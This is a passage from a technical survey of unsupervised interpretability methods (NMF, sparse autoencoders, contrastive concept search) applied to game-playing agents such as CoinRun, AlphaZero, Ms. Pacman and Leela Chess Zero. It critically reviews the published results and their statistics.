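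Data in which the cues disagree resolves the ambiguity. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proves this for a simple classifier. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and a first model uses only colour. A second model, trained to disagree with the first on unlabelled examples, will learn to use shape, but the proof requires those examples to combine colours and shapes in new ways. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly divides game levels into those that distinguish the true goal from the substitute and those that don't. In two of its three games, agents did well on the non-distinguishing levels however they had been trained, so scores on those levels don't show which goal an agent has learned.

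People became suspicious of the Pong agent in the first section because its decision tree contained an unexpected cue. The CoinRun agent is a more awkward case because the discovered concept was the one everybody hoped to find. The agent was using a shortcut even though the coin feature was real, its name was reasonable, and its effect on the value estimate had the right sign.

### Chess moves in AlphaZero

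*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used non-negative matrix factorisation alongside probes for human chess concepts, to find any concepts missing from the list prepared for the probes.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each produces 256 channels for every square of the board. The researchers used each square of 10,000 positions as a row of the matrix and found 36 features per block, or 720 in all. To interpret a feature, they showed how strong it was on each square of a diagram of the position.

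Some of the results are easy to follow. One feature in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and only towards the upper right. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's full range. This helps to explain why the probes became gradually better at predicting threats over the early blocks. A feature in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for evaluating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, and was strongly active on an undefended queen.

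NMF revealed some detail about how the network builds up its representation of the board, which a score for "threats" could not supply, but it added little beyond familiar chess ideas, at least among the features that anyone could name. Most of the features in later blocks remain unexplained. The researchers suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of features, that activations in later blocks may no longer line up with the squares they sit on, or that the features may be too complex to understand without the earlier ones. The unexplained features are a natural place to look for any chess concepts that AlphaZero has learned and people don't know, but NMF doesn't help interpret them.

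The researchers found that their interpretations of the features they could read held up in most of the randomly chosen positions they checked, but they regard no interpretation as definitive until someone has tested it quantitatively, preferably by changing the input. They also caution that when a probe seems to find a human concept, the network may instead represent something that merely accompanies it. In CoinRun, for example, the end wall accompanies the coin.

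### How much the designer decides

With NMF, researchers don't have to specify "coin" as a concept in advance, but the data still limited what the coin feature could mean. Coins never appeared in the left half of the CoinRun agent's view, because the agent is always in the centre and the coin was always ahead of it. Factorising these observations therefore could not show how the network would treat a coin the agent had already passed. Hilton and colleagues had also chosen the layer for its readable features and modified a standard network design to make it easier to interpret. The change that seemed to matter most was using five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object features in a single layer. Agents designed without interpretability in mind may be harder to read.

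NMF constrains the features less than clustering does, since a coin and a buzzsaw can both be present, but its constraints still affect the results. The user has to pick the number of features, and with only four, the less important ones are left out. Some of the attribution fell outside all the features, particularly in unusual frames such as the one with the imagined buzzsaw. Those frames are often the ones a person most wants explained, but they are too rare to have much influence on the factorisation. Because NMF ignored screen position, one feature could also respond to unrelated things in different places. The coin feature, for example, also responded to a white speed square in the top left corner that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed.

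The name "coin" is therefore incomplete even for ordinary levels. Hilton and colleagues found the second response only because they looked at the strongest example for each screen position. They had named the feature from the strongest patches overall, which can leave out a feature's weaker or rarer responses.

The checks were the best part of the study, and better than anything in the clustering work except the pruning of finite-state machines. But the edited agents all played levels with the coin at the end. Exposing the shortcut required someone to suspect that "get the coin" and "get to the end" might be different goals, and to build levels that separated them. That distinction came from people, much as a concept list would have, and not from the factorisation.

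## Sparse autoencoders trained on policy networks

Hilton and colleagues summarised the 32 channels of their CoinRun agent with 16 features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a dictionary of features several times larger than the activation vector, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, where single neurons often respond to unrelated things. It is less clear that small game-playing networks have this problem.

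### Why one neuron can carry several concepts

A layer with one neuron per concept would be easy to read, but 512 neurons could then represent only 512 concepts. A layer can represent more concepts if each has its own direction, a pattern across several neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model, calls it superposition when a layer of dimension $n$ linearly represents many more than $n$ features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some neurons must then respond to several features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) expects the same of robot policies.

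Two neurons in a network that plays Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, might have activations of (1, 0) when a ghost is near, (0, 1) when a power-up is near, and (0.6, 0.8) when the player is in a corner. The first neuron would respond to ghosts and corners, and the second to power-ups and corners, so neither would have a clear meaning by itself.

The drawback is interference. A ghost at strength 0.6 together with a power-up at strength 0.8 produces the same activations as a corner. This does little harm if the combination is rare, so superposition should be most common among concepts that are rarely present.

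Superposition occurs in some small networks that researchers built to study it. But a neuron that responds to several things doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that rotating a set of perpendicular features also spreads them over several neurons, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Neurons that respond to several things also appear in models with spare capacity.

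### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. The number of columns is the dictionary size. Training fits all of these to activations recorded from the agent, whose own weights stay fixed. A common loss, given for example in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), is

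$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. A top-k rule can replace the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, and neither version needs labels.

Suppose a dictionary contains the ghost, power-up and corner directions above, and the encoder uses the same directions with no offsets. For $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets 1.2 for the ghost, 1.6 for the power-up and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$ for the corner. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the largest value, which is the corner's. The decoder then returns $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which equals $x$.

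The sparsity penalty leads to the same choice. A ghost at 1.2 plus a power-up at 1.6 would also rebuild $x$ exactly, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.28, compared with 0.2 for a corner at 2. The penalty also pushes the learned strength slightly too low. A corner at 1.95 has a penalty of 0.195 and a squared error of 0.0025, so its total loss is 0.1975, which is less than 0.2. This is called shrinkage, and the top-k rule avoids it.

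If a ghost and a power-up really were nearby, the SAE's corner feature would still activate, with zero reconstruction error. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the network uses. The method assumes that the explanation with the fewest active features, or the weakest activations, is usually the true one.

### A deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2024) trained a small deep Q-network on Ms. Pacman for 20,000 games. The network reached an average score of 2,227 points. DuPlessie then recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer over another 20,000 games and used them to train an SAE with 2,048 features and $k = 50$.

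This layer feeds directly into the network's value estimates for the nine joystick positions. If the output weights are $W_Q$ and feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, then the feature adds

$$f_i\, W_Q\, d_i$$

to the nine estimates. Its effect on them is therefore easy to calculate, which is not true of features from earlier layers.

Feature 55 was active in 1.05% of frames, when the player was travelling left along the bottom of the maze. It made the player more likely to go up or carry on and less likely to turn back, which makes sense because the player had already eaten the dots behind it.

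Feature 1410 was active in 2.39% of frames, and only while the player was losing its last life, wherever on the screen this happened. Nobody would have thought to list this feature in advance. It pushed the joystick up and to the right, but by then the game ignores the joystick and no more points are available. DuPlessie concludes that the network had learned the concept of losing the last life although it had no use for it. That may be too generous, because these frames probably look distinctive, and a network can respond to a distinctive picture without representing what it means for the game.

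About 80% of the 2,048 features were dead, meaning they were never active in 1,000 test games. Since 50 features were active in every frame, each of the remaining 410 or so was active in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, although many of the live features were well below that. The cut-off may also be too strict. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that frequently active features in language models reflect real computations, such as keeping track of position.

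*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) repeated the procedure on 24 networks with average scores from 358 to 2,411. Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, and 17 of the 24 SAEs had fewer live features than the layer had neurons. The best networks tended to have a moderate number of live features. DuPlessie suggests that this may be the number the game requires, but the curve was fitted to just 24 networks and explains only a third of the variation in scores.

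If only a few hundred features can rebuild 512 activations, the layer may not need superposition, which is the usual reason for using an SAE. An SAE could still be useful for undoing a rotation, but this one didn't always separate concepts. Feature 63 was active both when the player was heading for the power-up in the top right corner and when a ghost it could eat was nearby. People usually blame such mixtures on a dictionary that is too small, but this one had more than a thousand unused entries. DuPlessie leaves the cause open.

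The Sokoban agent gives another reason for doubt, since an SAE found nothing interpretable in it beyond its individual channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that, for features that predict the agent's next move, the channels were on average 5.9% better than the SAE features on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is therefore worth checking a network's neurons before training an SAE. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later studied the agent's planning through the channels themselves.

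### Scoring features against a known board

In Ms. Pacman, there is no independent record of what the network represents, so it is hard to tell what an SAE has missed. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses board games instead, where a program can check whether a knight is on f3 or a piece is pinned. The networks are small language models that read a list of moves and predict the next one without seeing a board. One learned from 16 million human chess games, and the other from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Earlier researchers had used probes to show that both networks keep track of the board.

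For each game, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 features for 512 activations. They wrote a list $\mathcal{G}$ of yes-or-no board properties and used it to define two measures.

Coverage finds the single best feature for each property and averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \max_i F_1(f_i; g).$$

A feature counts as on when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The F1 score is high only if the property usually holds when the feature is on (precision) and the feature is usually on when the property holds (recall).

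Board reconstruction evaluates features jointly. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature that predicted a board property with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, they marked a property as true whenever any feature that predicted it was on, then compared the resulting board with the real one.

Suppose a white pawn is on e4 in 400 positions, and four features each detect a different 100 of them with no false positives. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score and the coverage for this property are both 0.4. Reconstruction is still perfect, because the four features together detect all 400 positions. The real dictionaries had many features like these, such as one that detects a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

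| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for the positions of pieces. The untrained network scores poorly, so the features reflect something the network learned. The SAEs score lower than the probes, which shows that the dictionaries miss information present in the activations. This is a drawback of working without labels, even for properties that are easy to read from the layer.

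Results were more mixed for strategic properties. The best features scored 0.33 for a pin and 0.38 for a fork, while probes scored 0.67 and 0.68. Coverage for "can give check next move" was 0.54, but an SAE on the untrained network got 0.52. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a property can score well without any learning if it correlates with the move number or with patterns in the notation. A coverage score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from an untrained network.

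The dictionaries also contained features that were not on the list. One responded to a knight on e2 or e7. Karvonen and colleagues think it may represent an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. The networks generally represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than white and black. In an earlier study of the chess network, probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, but probes for white and black didn't. A researcher who had tried only the white and black probes could have concluded that the network didn't represent the board.

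Such discoveries add to neither score, because a feature counts only if it matches something on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures depend on researchers' preconceptions.

### Dictionaries for stronger chess networks

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to Leela Chess Zero, a network in the AlphaZero tradition that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. The paper mainly uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector, so their features describe steps of the computation. It uses a similar method for the attention layers, which move information between squares.

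Three chess players rated how consistent the situations were in which each feature or neuron was active, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and single neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for selected features and used a program to test them. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. One for squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate had a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%. They attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several features each cover a narrow part of what the rule describes. If so, the rule describes a human concept for which the transcoder has no single feature.

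Lin and colleagues also used the features to study a mistake. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defensive duties connected with White's pawn on g2. This is a better example of discovery than another pawn detector, because nobody would have put this error on a list of chess concepts. However, it is a single position, picked as a case study.

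Some features of strong networks are hard to name briefly. *Chessformer* (2026) includes hand-written descriptions of features from Maia-3, a model that predicts human chess moves. The first ten features in one layer include a precise and easily understood one, a square to which a pawn can advance to attack an enemy bishop. Another is described as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", and one is marked as not interpretable.

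Even an accurately named feature may have little effect on the move the model chooses. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts the moves of players at a given skill rating. They chose positions in which the model blunders at low ratings and picks the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The model represented the relevant threats about as well when it blundered as when it picked the best move.

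Jiao and colleagues then strengthened SAE features associated with the relevant concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. The information was therefore available, but the model made little use of it when imitating a weak player. Training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations can't show whether the model uses the information they contain.

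### Adding the agent's action scores to the loss

One response is to train the SAE to predict the agent's choices as well. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine objects that vary in shape, colour and position, and has to put each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. There were two possible rules, both based on shape:

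| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so one attempt is enough to identify the rule. A sensible agent guesses, and switches rules if its first move is wrong. It should make half a mistake per game on average.

The agent was a six-layer transformer, trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues froze it and trained an SAE on its activations at the points where it chooses an object and a bucket. Their loss was

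$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\|f\|_1 + \alpha\,\|G(f) - \ell\|^2.$$

The first two terms are the usual ones. In the third, $\ell$ is the agent's vector of action scores, which determine the probability of each action, and $G$ is a linear function, trained along with the SAE, that predicts those scores from the features. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

This term can change the result. Suppose, for example, that the activations are (3, 1), where the first number depends on an object's colour and the second on its shape. The agent ignores colour, and its score for some action is ten times the second number, or 10. The SAE is limited to one feature, and we leave out the sparsity penalty for simplicity.

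- A colour feature rebuilds the 3 and misses the 1, so the reconstruction error is 1. It has no information about the action score. If $G$ predicts 0, the squared error is 100, which adds 10 to the loss and brings it to 11.
- A shape feature rebuilds the 1 and misses the 3, so the reconstruction error is 9. The action score is exactly right, and the loss is 9.

Without the third term, the SAE would learn colour instead of shape, because colour accounts for more of the activations. The ordinary loss favours features that describe what the layer represents, while the third term gives priority to features that help predict the agent's choice. This is useful for explaining an action but less so for finding out what else the network has learned, since a concept that doesn't affect the current scores may drop out of the dictionary.

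The term has limits even for explaining actions. The agent doesn't use $G$ to choose actions, so if two cues always occur together, $G$ can predict the scores from either one, regardless of which one the agent relies on. The action scores also cover only the next move, so they may not reveal a plan that becomes important later. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) looks at longer lines of play for this reason. A feature can also change the scores without affecting the game, as the last-life feature did in Ms. Pacman.

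*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), an earlier paper, avoids the separate function. It puts the rebuilt activations back into the network, runs the remaining layers, and penalises any difference between the new output probabilities and the original ones. The features then have to work with the network's own computation, which is a stricter requirement than predicting the scores from outside. A cue that always accompanies the real one could still satisfy it.

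Researchers can also train an SAE on the action scores themselves, but then the scale of the scores matters. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of an output layer that multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error in the first direction then counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second, so the SAE all but ignores the second. Removing this scaling raised the share of variance in the action scores explained by the SAE's reconstruction from 0.88 to 0.91 in a bargaining game and from 0.77 to 0.86 in the card game Goofspiel. But steering the Goofspiel policies with the learned features had a smaller effect than steering them with the best random directions.

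### What the rule-learning agents showed

Tan and colleagues tested their features against eight concepts, the four shapes and four buckets that the agent could choose. For each concept, they selected the features with a precision of at least 80%, then measured how often any of them was active when the concept applied. This recall was 78.5% for shapes and 100% for buckets.

The perfect score for buckets is less impressive than it looks because the bucket is part of the agent's action, and the loss explicitly rewarded features for predicting the action scores. Tan and colleagues don't report a comparison with $\alpha = 0$, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the extra term. Combining the features also lowered precision. When any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature added false positives.

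One SAE feature was active at the start of a game when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1, which is correct under rule 2 but not rule 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as one would expect of a first guess. Another feature was active when the agent correctly put squares into bucket 2 under rule 1. Neither "first guess" nor "square under rule 1" was among the eight concepts, so the SAE found concepts that weren't on the list. But Tan and colleagues had designed the task to produce a guess followed by a switch, and were looking for that strategy. The result is good evidence that an SAE can recover a known strategy, but weaker evidence that it can find an unexpected one.

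### How agents differ from language models

A language model's training text covers a wide range of subjects, whereas an agent's recordings contain only the situations its own policy leads to. DuPlessie made the Ms. Pacman games more varied by repeating the previous action 25% of the time. Without this, the game is deterministic, so the network would have played the same game every time. Some features that seemed dead might be active in situations the agent never reached.

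Games often start in the same way, so a feature can also seem to detect a situation when it only detects how far the game has gone. Karvonen and colleagues found an example in the first layer of their chess network, which has very little information about the board. An SAE on that layer scored 0.01 on board reconstruction when they left out pieces on their starting squares, and 0.52 when they included them. Early in a game, the move number is enough to guess where most pieces are.

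Features of agents are also harder to interpret from their outputs than features of language models. In a language model, one can look at the words that a feature makes more likely. Ms. Pacman has only nine joystick positions, and even these need interpretation. For example, feature 55 slightly favours pushing down when the player is already at the bottom of the maze, where the player can't go down and instead carries on to the left.

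Robot models are larger, and some of them predict future observations as well as movements. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) trains separate top-k SAEs for different models of this kind and for different sets of activations within them. It adds a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones don't. It also scales all activation vectors to the same length, which removes any information carried by their magnitude.

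### The assumptions that replace labels

Training an SAE requires no labelled concepts, but someone still has to choose which layer's activations to train it on. DuPlessie and Tan and colleagues used activations close to the agent's decision, which favours features about actions. Karvonen and colleagues chose the sixth of eight layers, where probes for board properties had worked well, so human chess concepts influenced their dictionaries before training started.

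SAE features are less restrictive than clusters, because ten independent concepts need only ten features. But the user decides how many features can be active at once, and a top-k rule applies the same number to every input. The Ms. Pacman SAE had to use 50 features for both a busy corner of the maze and the end of the game. The method also assumes that each concept has its own direction. Even the probes scored below 0.95 on six of the 15 types of property that Karvonen and colleagues tested on the chess network. The network may not represent these properties linearly, in which case an SAE would also have trouble finding them.

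Sparsity makes it harder to separate cues that always occur together. In CoinRun, the coin always came with the wall at the end of the level. If their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are present at strength 1, two separate features reconstruct (1, 1) with a sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a penalty of only 1.41, and under a top-k rule it takes up one place instead of two. An SAE trained on ordinary levels would therefore tend to merge the coin and the wall, even if the network represents them separately. Adding the action scores to the loss would not help, since both cues predict the same moves in those levels.

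Naming and checking features reintroduces the designer's concepts. Karvonen and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Jiao and colleagues all used lists of human concepts to judge or select their features. These lists make the results measurable, but features that match nothing on them get no credit. DuPlessie found the last-life feature by looking through game frames, and a list of useful Ms. Pacman concepts would probably not have included it.

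## Finding concepts by contrasting chosen and rejected plans

Researchers usually train an SAE on one moment of play at a time, but a chess plan takes several moves, and a single position may not reveal its purpose. Another approach is to compare the line of play an agent chose with lines it considered and rejected, and look for something in the activations that separates them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first released as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They were looking for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, rather than checking it for faults, and this aim shaped most of their choices.

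### Searching for a vector

AlphaZero chooses moves by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses AlphaZero's network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. The search records how often it visited each move and how promising the results looked. From these records, Schut and colleagues selected the line AlphaZero preferred and some inferior lines it had also explored.

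They represent a concept as a vector $v$ with one entry per activation in a layer, so that the dot product $v^\top z$ scores a position with activations $z$. Among all vectors that satisfy a set of constraints, they choose the one with the smallest $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This tends to leave most entries at zero. For a concept that is visible in single positions, the problem is

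$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every position } i \text{ that shows the concept.}$$

This version needs labelled positions, and Schut and colleagues used it only to validate the method. The version for plans replaces the labels with AlphaZero's own preferences:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}.$$

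Here $z_t^+$ is the activation vector $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ is the activation vector at the same depth in a rejected line that branched off at move $j$. The lines run to depth $T$, and the last branch starts five moves before that so that every rejected line is long enough to compare. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

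As printed, both problems are trivially solved by the zero vector, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. In practice, the constraints therefore have to require the chosen line to score higher than the rejected one by some margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 and a layer has two activations, one that rises with the material a player has won and one that rises with the space the player controls. At a single depth, the chosen line has activations (3, 2) and a rejected line has (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 1) and the constraint is $2v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$. The solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, with a norm of 0.5, because using only the second activation would take a norm of 1. The solution uses only the first activation, so the concept appears to be "material".

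We can add another rejected line with activations (4, 1), which wins more material than the chosen line but controls less space. The vector (0.5, 0) no longer scores the chosen line higher, since it gives this line 2 and the chosen line only 1.5. The new constraint is $-v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest vector that satisfies both constraints is (0, 1), so the concept is now "space".

Extra rejected lines can therefore rule out a wrong explanation, which is why Schut and colleagues let them branch off at several depths. The result also depends on the scale of each activation. With only the first rejected line, the method gave "material" because the chosen and rejected lines differed more in that activation. If the second activation were four times as large, the same two lines would give "space".

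The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each, and one plan provides far fewer constraints than that, so some vector will almost always separate the two sets of positions, whether or not they differ in any meaningful way. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected lines, $-v$ would separate them just as well. Finding a vector is therefore very little evidence of a concept, and most of the evidence has to come from testing the candidates afterwards.

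### Choosing where to look

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. Ideas that separate the two versions must have come late in training, when AlphaZero was already very strong.

To choose layers, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions and compared the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions they occupy) for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In the policy layer, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs had nearly equal ranks, 728 and 730. The researchers treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but an extra direction could equally come from odd positions that contain no idea worth learning.

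Human concepts also seem to fit late layers worst. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different grandmaster-strength network encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% for deeper layers.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

A vector found from one position can be applied to others. Schut and colleagues looked for positions where AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher on the same vector than a rejected line at every depth, and called these positions the concept's prototypes. Each prototype works as a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

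The teachability filter uses prototypes to train an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one that agrees with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The checkpoint trains on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities resemble the finished network's, and the researchers then measure how often the two agree on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

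For the surviving concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play did. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, and they did worse than the prototype-trained students even when tested on random positions. The prototypes may be good training data in general, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the student learned one particular concept.

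The novelty filter compares each vector with the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games. A singular value decomposition gives a list of perpendicular directions for each set of games, $u_i^{h}$ for the human games and $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero's. The score is the difference between the errors in rebuilding $v$ from the first $k$ directions of each list:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2 .$$

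For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k = 1$. If the first direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's, the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, and the score is 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 175 of every 10,000 would survive both filters.

A positive score shows that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games when AlphaZero's network represents both. People may still know the idea, since grandmasters may understand plans that rarely appear in their games. Schut and colleagues also accept that a new concept may combine familiar ones in an unfamiliar setting.

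### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts and worked through three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they solved puzzles without help. In phase 2 they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and in phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases at random and never told the participants which puzzles shared a concept.

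| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average and call the gain statistically significant. That figure is hard to reconcile with the counts, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the concepts. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The 13 concepts are also not independent, since they came from only four people.

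The bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group. All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines for the concepts they were tested on. A group that studied its lines for unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from learning AlphaZero's general style, or from realising that the obvious move was usually wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed participants to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible. Their experiment with student networks did include a comparison with random positions, which also helped. They describe the grandmaster study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

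One of the taught concepts shows how hard it is to say what the participants learned. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, then retreats to e3 when a black pawn attacks it. The detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king and makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero repositions its queen and later sacrifices a pawn close to its own king. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

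Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept loosely as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, which could describe much of good chess. To be more specific, they built a graph linking the vector to concepts that people had already labelled, and found connections to "space" and "recapture". They therefore used human vocabulary to explain a concept they had begun searching for without it.

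### A contrastive autoencoder for Leela Chess Zero

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart learned a whole dictionary of vectors from such contrasts in Leela Chess Zero, instead of solving a separate problem for each vector. Poupart sampled the lines from the network's own outputs, without a tree search, and drew the rejected lines from the moves left after removing the network's first choice.

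Each input to the SAE joins two activation vectors, one from the starting position and one from a later position in a line. The features form two groups. The common features $c$ should describe what the chosen and rejected lines share, and the differentiating features $d$ should describe what separates them. Poupart added this term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1 .$$

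The plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected lines. The first part is zero when the common features have the same strengths in both lines. The second part is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both. For example, the second part is 0 for $d^+ = (3, 0)$ and $d^- = (0, 1)$, but 3 for $d^+ = (3, 0)$ and $d^- = (1, 1)$. Another term trained the differentiating features to show which line a position came from.

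For a layer with 256 activations, an average of 73 of the 2,048 features were active, which is reasonably sparse. The reconstruction explained 81% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.81$). However, the differentiating features were barely more useful than the common features for telling chosen from rejected lines. A linear classifier had an F1 score of 0.57 with the differentiating features, 0.54 with the common features, which ideally carry no such information, and 0.58 with both. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. Many of the rejected moves may have been nearly as good as the chosen ones, which would leave little difference to detect.

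Poupart picked out some features that looked meaningful, including one that seemed to respond to threats by a rook. Others were not useful as concepts. One mostly responded to the corner square a1, whatever was happening in the game. Another was active on almost every square in one line of play and inactive on a comparison board. It worked like an entry in a lookup table, which shows that contrasting plans doesn't prevent an SAE from memorising them.

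### Concepts without names, and flaws without filters

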